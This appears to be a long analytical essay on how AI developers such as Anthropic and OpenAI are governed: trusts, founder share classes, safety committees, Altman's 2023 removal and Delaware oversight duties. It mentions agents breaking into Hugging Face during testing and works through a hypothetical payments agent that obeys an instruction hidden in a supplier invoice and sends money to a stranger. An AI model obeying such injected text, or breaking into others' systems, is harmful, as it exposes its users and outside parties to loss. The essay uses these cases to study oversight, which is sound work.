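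In other respects, electing directors is the broader power, because a board can act on any matter, including the testing budget and the choice of chief executive. A right to halt covers only the decisions its drafters anticipated, and executives can argue that a "limited preview" is not a release. Directors who know they can lose their seats may also follow their electors' wishes before anyone threatens to remove them. Outsiders would see little sign of this influence, so they would find it hard to tell an effective trust from an idle one.

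### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share that lets it elect four of the company's seven directors. The trust can also remove the directors it elects, according to Financial Express, but its share carries no claim on profits and no vote on ordinary shareholder matters.

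Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The arrangements are meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that it is a "purpose trust", whose trustees must serve a purpose that mirrors the company's own, whereas most trusts exist to benefit particular people.

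A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees for neglecting their duty. Under the 2023 terms of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the company could enforce the trust, and so could groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. This clause does not mention the public, whom the trust is supposed to protect. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the listing, drew attention to the clause.

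Anthropic's trust took more than two years to appoint a majority of the board. In December 2023 it elected one of five directors. Ewan Kingston, who works on business ethics, notes in a forum comment that Anthropic announced a trust-appointed majority only on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Kingston says the trust "kinda" kept to its promised timetable.

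The trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A company spokesperson said so in 2023, in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and said this would stay true after the trust gained its majority. NDTV Profit reads Anthropic's 2026 prospectus the same way. The trust could, however, elect four directors who were willing to dismiss him. Even if they did, he would still be a director, because his seat is not one of the trust's four.

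Press accounts of the prospectus describe no right for the trust to block a release, order a test or set a safety standard. The 2023 charter entitled the trust, however, to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business. This notice is useful, but it may not cover a release that executives approve without going to the board.

The trustees' backgrounds also matter, because trustees can act only on what they understand. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Other trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A trustee without technical knowledge or independent staff has to rely on the company's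 own account of a model's risks, or on the directors, two of whom sit on a board committee for safety and risk.

### The founders' share and the public's shares

Anthropic's seven co-founders control a second special share, Class F, through a company called Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders decide how to use it by majority, with one vote each. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a report by CNBC, adds that the 50.1% does not change with how much of Anthropic the founders own or when the company issues new shares.

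Anthropic's founders together own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Their individual holdings are almost equal, so four founders with about 6% of the company between them can decide any general vote.

Public investors hold Class A shares, which carry one vote each and together make up the other 49.9% of the vote. Founder LLC can therefore defeat a candidate even if every public investor votes for that candidate. Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google hold some Class N shares, which ordinarily have no vote. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few special matters but no claim on profits.

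Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of the board. This exempts it from the usual requirement that only independent directors sit on the committee that handles board nominations. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, according to a Reuters report published by KSL. She is the company's president and board chair, and Dario Amodei's sister.

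The trust and the founders each choose some of the directors, and neither can remove the other's. The founders choose fewer, but they also run the company. If the founders wanted to release a model and the trust's four directors wanted to wait, all four would have to vote for the delay, probably relying on evidence that the founders' staff had prepared.

The founders' share is not permanent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a founder can lose membership of the LLC by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". The share starts to expire when no more than two founders or their successors remain. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO*, this must remain the case for 90 days before a 450-day transition begins, so the process takes about a year and a half in total. A supermajority of the founders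 can also give up the share earlier. The mention of successors suggests that the share could outlast several of the founders.

Once the share has gone, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms. Shareholders with such a board normally vote on only a third of the seats each year, so an outsider who buys most of the shares needs at least two annual meetings to take control of the board. Many companies once adopted this structure to defend against hostile takeovers. It would hinder a buyer who wanted to take over Anthropic and drop its safety commitments, but also shareholders who wanted to replace careless directors.

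### How Anthropic could change the trust's powers

The security of the trust's authority depends on the rules for amending it. Under the 2023 terms, a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Lawyers writing for the Harvard forum called this a failsafe against the trustees, while a critic took it to mean that investors could disable the trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a reading of the company's charter from before the listing, found that an amendment also needed the support of at least 75% of the board. On a board of seven that would be six directors, so the trust's four directors could have blocked any change as long as they kept their seats and agreed with each other.

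The listing changed the terms, and Mowshowitz reads the new documents as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The employees' votes presumably come from their Class E shares, which expire at the same time as the founders' share. After both expire, according to The Business Times, taking the board seats back from the trust requires approval from 85% of all Class A shares. Holders of just over 15% could then keep the trust in place, and the founders' present stake is about two-thirds of that.

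The trust may therefore be more secure after the founders leave than it is now. While they remain, its independence depends on founders and staff not uniting against it. Anthropic allocates Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares employees have pledged to charity, but such a pledge does not necessarily weaken an employee's interest in growth.

### OpenAI, Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet

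The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, has broader appointment rights than Anthropic's trust. Under the restructuring of October 2025, it appoints every director of OpenAI's commercial company and can replace them at any time. It also received about 26% of the equity, slightly less than Microsoft, so it has more to spend on its charitable work when OpenAI's value rises. Anthropic's trustees gain nothing when Anthropic's value rises. The Foundation therefore benefits from profitable releases whose safety it is supposed to judge.

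The two OpenAI boards also had nearly the same members when the restructuring took effect. Altman sat on both, and the computer scientist Zico Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not also a director of the company. A body that can replace a board provides little outside check if its members would have to vote against themselves. But directors who serve on both boards learn of problems sooner than trustees who meet separately. OpenAI has also given a safety committee of the Foundation authority over releases, which is a more direct power than any described in press accounts of the prospectus for Anthropic's trust.

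Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds shares with ten votes each. He owns about 14% of the company but casts about 61% of the votes, so he can decide every board election, including his own. Elon Musk holds a similar position at SpaceX, which now includes xAI and listed in June 2026. The Straits Times contrasts that listing, which concentrated power in Musk, with Anthropic's, which spreads it among seven people. Zuckerberg and Musk are also chief executives of the companies they control. The directors of either company can in theory dismiss its chief executive, but he could then vote them out.

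Alphabet, which owns Google, has three classes of shares. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the Class B shares and together cast slightly more than half of all votes. Neither is chief executive or has a majority alone, but together they could replace the board.

| Company | Who can remove directors | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can block a release |
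|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust for four seats, the founders' share for three | The board | Executives or the board; the trust only through its directors |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, for every seat | The board | Executives, the board or the Foundation's safety committee |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | The board, which Zuckerberg elects | Executives, including Zuckerberg, or the board |
| SpaceX | Musk | The board, which Musk elects | Executives, including Musk, or the board |
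| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they agree | The board | Executives or the board |

The table omits ordinary shareholders, who can vote on directors at all of these companies except OpenAI. Where founders hold a majority of the votes, ordinary shareholders cannot outvote them.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors had unusual freedom in November 2023. They governed a non-profit that controlled the business. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* notes that they had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion without getting a seat on the board. Three of the six directors worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora.

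On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned the same day. The directors had the legal power to do this without permission from Microsoft, the other investors or the staff. They named an interim chief executive, and then on Sunday night a different one.

On Monday, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group, and it offered to hire their colleagues too. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to its technology, so the staff could expect to continue much of the same work there, which made their threat to leave credible. Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed the employees' letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Investors also pressed for Altman's return, and five days after the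 dismissal he was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. D'Angelo kept his, and two new directors joined him.

Nobody had overruled the board. Its members could have refused to give way, but they would then have had full legal control of a company with few employees left. They did get some concessions, as Altman agreed to an investigation and did not return to the board until March 2024. But the right to direct a company gives a board much less power if the people who do the work can move elsewhere within days.

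The reasons for the dismissal are still in dispute. The board said in its statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Many people assumed the cause was a conflict over safety, but Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive, said that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that Altman had withheld information for years, that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that he had misinformed directors several times about the company's safety processes. Sutskever later testified that he had written a long memo for the outside directors in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying.

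OpenAI gives a different account. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. According to the summary, the old board removed Altman because trust had broken down, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale also found that his conduct did not require his removal. These accounts overlap, because a chief executive who gives directors inaccurate information about safety processes leaves them with a problem of both trust and control, even if no particular product worries them.

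The episode is good evidence of how hard it is for a board to remove a popular chief executive against the wishes of staff and partners. It is weaker evidence about whether a board could halt an AI system, because the directors never tried to. Employees might not have threatened to leave over a month's delay to a model, especially if the board had explained its reasons. The directors had also prepared badly, with no permanent successor, public explanation or understanding with Microsoft in place.

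Anthropic's investors and customers asked that weekend whether the same thing could happen there. Brian Israel, then the company's general counsel, told them it could not. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine it happening at Anthropic.

### The amoral drift argument

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that governance structures such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's are unlikely to withstand commercial pressure. The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it in 2017 to explain how a company can abandon a social aim that most of its shareholders support.

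Their explanation is based on takeovers. Suppose a company has 1,000 equal shareholders, each of whom would give up $500 to keep its safety programme. A bidder who plans to scrap the programme offers each of them $100 more than their shares are worth. If one shareholder could decide for everyone, she would refuse, because the programme is worth more to her than the $100. But suppose she thinks her decision has only a 1% chance of determining the outcome. She then gains $100 for certain by selling, against an expected loss of $5 (1% of $500), so she sells. The others reason the same way, and the programme ends although every shareholder wanted to keep it.

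Anthropic's special shares block this route, since a buyer of ordinary shares could not take control of the board. But the argument about AI developers also describes a second route, through the company's dependence on investors, suppliers and staff. Training advanced models takes huge amounts of money and computing power, and a small number of sought-after researchers. Investors and suppliers want a return, and staff receive much of their pay in shares. All of them can withhold something the company cannot replace quickly. When the guardians of the mission try to impose a costly decision, these groups threaten to leave the company or stop funding it, and the guardians must either give way or lose the company. Founders who foresee this may weaken the governance structure in advance to attract money.

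OpenAI's history fits this description well. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, added a business with capped returns for investors in 2019, reversed its board's most important decision in 2023 and removed the caps in 2025.

Anthropic now has similar dependencies. The Tech Portal puts its commitments to purchases and leases at about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. That is about $5.8 billion a month, slightly more than the company's average monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic can delay a model more easily than it can delay these payments. The Business Times quotes Amodei's warning about buying too much computing power, in which he says that if growth comes a year late, "you go bankrupt". It also points out that Google and Amazon are Anthropic's investors, suppliers, distributors and competitors.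 Either could put pressure on Anthropic without a vote, as Microsoft did with OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic's employees may also have a formal way to overrule the trust, whereas OpenAI's had to threaten to resign.

One reply is that drift can stop when changing the structure requires the consent of somebody who does not gain from the change. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a plan that would have ended its non-profit's control of the business. It dropped that part in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and could have gone to court. Investors still got most of what they wanted, including the end of the caps on their returns, but the non-profit kept the right to appoint the board. Foundations have also controlled some large companies for decades. When Novo Nordisk's foundation clashed with the company's directors in 2025, it did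 not give way, and staff did not leave with the directors. However, that dispute was about how quickly to replace board members at a company in commercial trouble, and nobody had to give up a profitable product.

The reply seems right about legal rights but less convincing about their use. Outside consent can preserve a foundation's power to appoint directors, but it does not give those directors the staff, money or computing power they would need to survive a confrontation. Drift in a company's structure also does not show how the company would have behaved with an ordinary board. OpenAI held back a model in September 2026, after the changes that critics regard as drift.

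### Founder control and safety

Founders with a secure majority of votes need not fear that impatient investors will replace them, which can reduce what they personally lose by being cautious. Suppose a founder owns 10% of the developer of the payments agent and controls its board. On the earlier figures, a delay would leave the company $45 million worse off and spare outsiders $80 million of expected harm. Her share of the loss would be $4.5 million, so she will delay if she values avoiding each dollar of harm to others at 5.6 cents or more of her own money ($4.5 million divided by $80 million). A founder who owned the whole company would bear the full $45 million, so she would have to value it at 56 cents or more.

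The same separation of votes from ownership lets a founder pursue other goals while bearing only part of the financial cost. If she would pay $5 million of her own money to be first to market, she will reject a delay even when it would benefit the company by up to $50 million, because only a tenth of that benefit is hers. Ordinary shareholders would want the delay but could not force it. Founder control gives more weight to whatever the founder cares about, which may be safety, speed or winning.

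Anthropic says in its prospectus that it may take decisions that conflict with its financial interests, and that it has chosen not to build image and video generators to keep its computing power for research and safety. It also restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. The company took these decisions before its listing, when the founders' share could not yet protect it from public investors, so they are evidence of what the founders wanted but don't show whether the share had any effect.

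Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, calls the arrangement "deviously self-serving" and thinks investors should pay much less for shares with so little influence. The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day, above the offer price of $83, so investors did not seem to mind. But the company had sold only about 6% of its shares, and the short supply may have raised the price regardless of governance.

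Meta is the main example of founder control working against investors who ask for safety. Shareholders of US companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. These proposals are usually non-binding, but a large vote in favour embarrasses directors and can lead a company to negotiate. Over several years, shareholders asked Meta to set targets for reducing harm to children on its platforms and to publish figures on its progress. The board opposed the proposals, and they failed.

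All ten shareholder proposals at Meta's meeting in May 2026 failed. Zuckerberg's votes made this almost certain. Because he controls 61% of the votes, a proposal he opposes receives only 29% even if it wins three-quarters of the rest. In August, the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The Straits Times presents the settlement as the cost of ignoring shareholders. Meta might have avoided some of that cost if it had set targets when shareholders first asked. But it could also have published the figures and left its products unchanged, so the settlement does not prove that a different share structure would have protected children.

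Shareholders have made similar requests about AI. In 2024, a trade union fund asked Apple to report on its use of AI and on any ethical guidelines it had adopted. Apple has no controlling shareholder, and the proposal won more than a third of the votes. At Meta and Alphabet, the founders' votes were enough to defeat proposals on AI-generated misinformation. Anthropic's founders will have the same power, since the Class F share also counts in votes on shareholder proposals.

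Giving ordinary shareholders more votes would not reliably make AI companies more careful. Tesla has one vote per share, and its shareholders still rejected the 2025 proposal on sustainability targets in executive pay by a wide margin. Investors who own shares in many companies have some reason to care about harm that one company does to the others, and pension funds may care about their members' children. Other investors want faster growth. Founders who hold a majority of the votes can ignore both the investors who warn about harm and those who press for growth.

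## What boards must oversee and what they can stop

Directors with secure seats can still fail to stop a dangerous AI system because they may not hear about the danger in time. The board of a large US company typically meets seven or eight times a year, and most of what it knows about a product comes from the executives who want to sell it.

### From an engineer's test to a director's vote

Suppose an engineer at the developer of the payments agent runs 400 test payments two weeks before the release. In six of them, the agent obeys an instruction hidden in a supplier's invoice and sends the money to a stranger's account. She enters the results in the test log, and her team leader writes a summary that gives the agent a success rate of 98.5%. A review group of senior safety staff reads the summary and recommends release with extra monitoring, although two members would rather wait. The chief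 executive then tells the board's safety committee that the review group has cleared the agent. The committee approves the release without learning that a stranger can redirect payments.

Everyone in this chain told the truth, but each person left out something the next one needed. A board can limit such omissions by deciding in advance what must be reported to it in full. It could require a report of every test in which the agent moved money against its owner's wishes, and the reasons of anyone in the review group who disagreed. Without such a rule, people working to a deadline decide which faults are serious enough to mention.

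The committee also has to give an order that somebody can check. If it tells executives to "address" the fault, they can decide when they have done so. It could instead forbid the release until fewer than one in 10,000 hidden instructions succeeds, and have staff outside the product team run the tests and report the results directly to the committee. This standard is demanding, because testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. They would also have to confirm that the version on sale is the one they tested.

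Evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, suggests that oversight can fail because executives skip safety reviews. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports testimony by Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, that Sam Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board that reviews models before release. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. Musk's lawyer alleged something similar about GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's governance expert, asked to assume the allegation was true, said a board could not accept such conduct. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, and its verdict does not confirm these accounts.

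A company can also release a product without telling its board. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, former OpenAI director Shivon Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the company launching ChatGPT without communicating with directors. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but her account agrees with Helen Toner's.

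Even a review group that follows its procedure can reach a disputed answer if the criteria are vague. In February 2026, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety plan when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it had relied on indirect tests and expert judgement, including that of its internal Safety Advisory Group. Fortune (2026) reports that the company admits it has no definitive way to measure how long a model can work on its own, the ability in dispute. A director who receives the group's conclusion without this admission would think the matter more settled than it is.

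Sometimes staff see a warning sign without recognising it, as OpenAI's staff did when they noticed the traffic before the Hugging Face break-in. A better reporting line to the board would not have helped until somebody understood what the traffic meant.

### The duty of oversight

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, so their directors owe a duty of oversight. They must make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system for the company's central risks and to respond to warnings from that system.

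The duty comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company whose employees had paid doctors to refer patients. Caremark pleaded guilty to fraud and paid about $250 million. Shareholders then brought a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. The judge, William Allen, approved a modest settlement because he thought the case against the directors was weak. But he said a board must try in good faith to ensure a reporting system exists. He called the claim that directors had failed in this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

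In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this standard and described two ways to breach it. Directors may utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or they may set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, so that they do not learn of problems that need their attention. The court treated both as breaches of the duty of loyalty. A Delaware company's charter can protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. The shareholders' bank, AmSouth, had paid $50 million in penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions. The shareholders lost because the bank had a compliance department that reported to the board, and the court found that the failure of that system did not prove bad faith.

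*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) strengthened the duty. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to report serious findings. Managers had received worrying test results for years, but the board's minutes showed no discussion of them. Blue Bell replied that it had followed food regulations and that managers had briefed directors on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream, and the board itself had to make some effort to monitor it.

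In 2023, a lower Delaware court ruled in a McDonald's case that company officers owe the duty too. Shareholders accused the former head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge, Travis Laster, held that officers must collect information about the areas they run and report serious warnings upwards. A chief executive is usually responsible for the whole company, and a head of AI safety for a narrower part of it. In the payments example, an officer who knew about the redirected payments and deliberately kept them from the board could therefore be liable. Laster dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors weeks later because they had responded when they learned of the problem.

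Shareholders seldom win these cases. They must show bad faith, meaning that directors knew they were failing in their duty, and a poor decision or slow response does not prove that. They must also usually persuade the court, before any trial, that most of the board could not fairly decide whether the company should sue. This takes detailed evidence from inside the company, but since Delaware changed its law in 2025, shareholders can generally demand only formal records, such as minutes and the papers that directors received. If those records show that directors regularly discussed a risk, the claim will probably fail.

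Courts also distinguish breaking the law from taking a business risk that turns out badly. In 2009, a Delaware judge dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors, who had allegedly ignored signs of trouble in the mortgage market, because assessing such risks is part of running a bank. Some harm from AI would look more like Citigroup's losses than like contaminated food. The freight agent's late cancellations hurt hauliers, but they may be legal. An agent that breaks into another company's computers raises a more serious legal problem, and directors who ignored reports of it would be at greater risk of being held liable.

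On the law firm WilmerHale's podcast, the litigator Jessica Lewis said that Delaware's courts had not yet addressed an oversight claim about AI. She noted that two recent oversight claims on other subjects had survived a motion to dismiss, which is unusual. According to an article on Mondaq, directors have little to measure their oversight of AI against. A board that follows the detailed rules for audit committees can be fairly sure that it has not utterly failed to oversee the accounts, but there are no comparable rules for AI.

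### The Boeing 737 MAX case

In October 2018, a new Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, automated software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had not mentioned the software in the pilots' manual.

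Shareholders sued the directors in Delaware, alleging, largely from the company's own records, that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. Safety had no regular place on the board's agenda, and although managers sometimes mentioned it, nobody had to report on it. Employees' safety complaints went to managers but didn't reach the board. After the first crash, directors accepted the chief executive's assurances that the plane was safe. The board treated the crash largely as a publicity problem and didn't start its own investigation into the plane.

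In September 2021, the judge, Morgan Zurn, refused to dismiss the oversight claims against the directors. She found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach. They alleged that the board had no system for monitoring aircraft safety, which was as central to Boeing as food safety was to Blue Bell, and that it had ignored the warning from the Lion Air crash. Courts must assume at this stage that the allegations are true, and she did not decide whether the software was badly designed or whether better oversight would have prevented either crash.

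The parties settled two months later for $237.5 million. The directors' insurers paid it to Boeing, and the directors paid nothing themselves. Boeing also agreed to appoint another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, to keep the jobs of chair and chief executive separate, and to publish an annual safety report. It also agreed to have an ombudsperson hear concerns from employees who certify aircraft on the regulator's behalf. The payment was large for this kind of case but was about 1% of what the crashes had cost Boeing, by most estimates more than $20 billion.

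Boeing set up a board committee for aerospace safety in August 2019. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. Investigators blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight in Boeing's factories. The committee and experienced directors did not ensure that information about the missing bolts reached anyone who would stop the plane from leaving the factory. The accident doesn't prove that the committee was useless, since there might have been more accidents without it.

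### From flight software to AI

The Boeing ruling applies most naturally to companies whose main product is AI. A developer that sells little else would struggle to argue that model safety is a side issue. If its board had no committee, schedule or reporting rule for safety and a model then caused a disaster, shareholders could file nearly the same complaint as Boeing's shareholders did. But a court might reasonably regard AI at the freight company as one operational matter among many.

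A crash that kills 189 people is also an obvious warning, while early signs of trouble with an AI system may be a few odd results in a log. Directors can more easily claim that they did not understand such signs, and an honest failure to understand is not bad faith. Aircraft makers must also follow detailed safety laws, which helped the Boeing shareholders show that safety was the board's responsibility.

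Derivative suits compensate the company for its own losses, so they are also weak where outsiders bear most of the harm. Boeing itself lost billions because airlines cancelled orders and regulators grounded the plane. If an AI agent does $5 billion of damage and the developer bears only $1 billion, shareholders can sue the directors over the $1 billion at most. The duty therefore gives directors a personal reason to attend to risk, but does little to increase the share of the harm that the firm bears.

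Courts applying this duty also ask whether a board tried to oversee a risk, and rarely examine how well it did so. The safety committee in the payments example received a report and discussed it, which is probably enough to protect its members from liability, even though the report left out the redirected payments. A cautious lawyer would advise every AI developer to set up a safety committee, so having one is weak evidence that a board would stop anything.

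### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has unusually strong written powers. When OpenAI formed it in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member. He left that September, when it became an independent oversight committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) said that company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until its concerns were met. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

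The committee became more important in October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California made it one of their conditions for not opposing OpenAI's restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments the state secured. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, not the company. It can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow its release. Its chair cannot be a director of the company but may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees.

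The terms also limit what the company's directors may consider. On safety and security, they must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. The memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) applies this rule to every decision that safety committee members make in that role. In the earlier inequality, directors would leave out the company's lost profit and count harm to outsiders in full. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had criticised the restructuring, called the rule "a critical foundational requirement". But a director could still argue that a delay harms the mission, because a less careful rival would take the lead or because OpenAI needs revenue to pay for safety research. Directors can bring commercial reasons back into the discussion this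 way, and an outsider would find it hard to show that they were insincere.

The committee's authority is clearest for releases. The California memorandum also provides for the committee to have "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which could include training and internal tests, but the most drastic power it lists is halting a release. Agents can do harm before release, as the ones that broke into Hugging Face did while still in testing. If the company and the committee disagreed about stopping a training run, they might also have to argue over whether the approval right covers that decision.

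The chair's right to information also has a gap. Kolter receives everything the company's board regularly receives, plus any other safety information the board is given, but this clause doesn't entitle him to hear of a problem if executives haven't told the directors. Another clause helps by letting the Foundation use the company's staff, research and models for free when it reasonably needs them, though someone has to suspect a problem to know what to ask for. If the two sides disagree, the Foundation's board decides.

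The agreements give the states some means of enforcement. OpenAI must tell California before it materially changes the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court would hear disputes about the memorandum. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. California may hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review major structural changes, such as a sale of control or a new mission, and not to check whether a particular model was safe to release.

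### Paul Christiano joins the committee

Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee on 9 September 2026. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he also joined the company's board, but the Foundation's announcement lists him as a non-voting observer on that board. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, but in that role he will take no part in evaluating models or in matters concerning OpenAI.

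Christiano's appointment gives the committee a second AI specialist who has no seat on the company's board. The Delaware terms require the Foundation to have at least two directors who are not on the company's board within a year of the restructuring, and he joined about seven weeks before that deadline.

Christiano has continued to warn about AI risk since joining OpenAI's board. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* quotes a statement he published just after joining. He sees a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term" and thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He said he joined because OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion, and he asked outsiders to judge developers by behaviour and results that they can verify. A director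 who says this in public is unlikely to accept a reassuring summary without questioning it, though he has only one vote on the committee.

### Powers that somebody has used

When the restructuring took effect, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the committee had ever stopped anything. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal. According to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

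In May 2026 he testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial as it happened. This is better evidence than a charter because it was given in court and concerns particular decisions. But their report does not identify the models or the length of any delay. It also leaves out whether executives had already intended to wait. A company that would have delayed anyway might welcome a formal request, since it could cite the request to staff and investors as the reason for the delay. Publishing the dates and model names after a year would settle much of this while revealing little confidential information.

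It is also unclear whether the committee was responsible for OpenAI's best-known decision to hold back a model, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems explained the decision in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, but she did not attribute it to the committee.

Anthropic's board has a two-member safety and risk committee, according to the Reuters report on its prospectus that KSL published. The members are Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former White House official who was once Microsoft's finance chief. Narasimhan comes from an industry that must prove its products are safe before selling them, but neither man is an AI specialist. The report mentions no power for the committee to halt a release and no occasion on which it changed one. Its members could take a concern to the full board, which can stop a release.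 OpenAI's committee sits in a separate organisation and can order a halt itself. It is formally the stronger of the two, and it is also the one with a publicly documented request for delay. Anthropic's board and executives may have disagreed less often, or the company may have said less about their disagreements.

### How many boards oversee AI

Boards have become much more likely to tell investors that they oversee AI, though the figures depend on what counts as oversight. Miriam Vogel of EqualAI, a non-profit that advises companies on AI governance, said on the WilmerHale podcast that board oversight had grown by more than 84%, and by 150% since 2022. The advisory firm ISS-Corporate reported the same percentages. It found that about 31% of S&P 500 companies disclosed some board oversight of AI in the year to September 2024, which implies that about one in eight did in 2022.

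The accounting firm EY found higher figures in the 2025 filings of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue. About 40% had made at least one board committee responsible for AI, up from 11% a year earlier, and 44% mentioned AI in describing their directors' qualifications. The share for 2026 is probably higher still. But a mention of AI may refer to a career in machine learning or to a few years at a software company. Many boards seem to have assigned oversight of AI before they had directors who could do it. Vogel also cited a McKinsey survey in which 66% of directors said their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI, and about a third said AI was not on the agenda.

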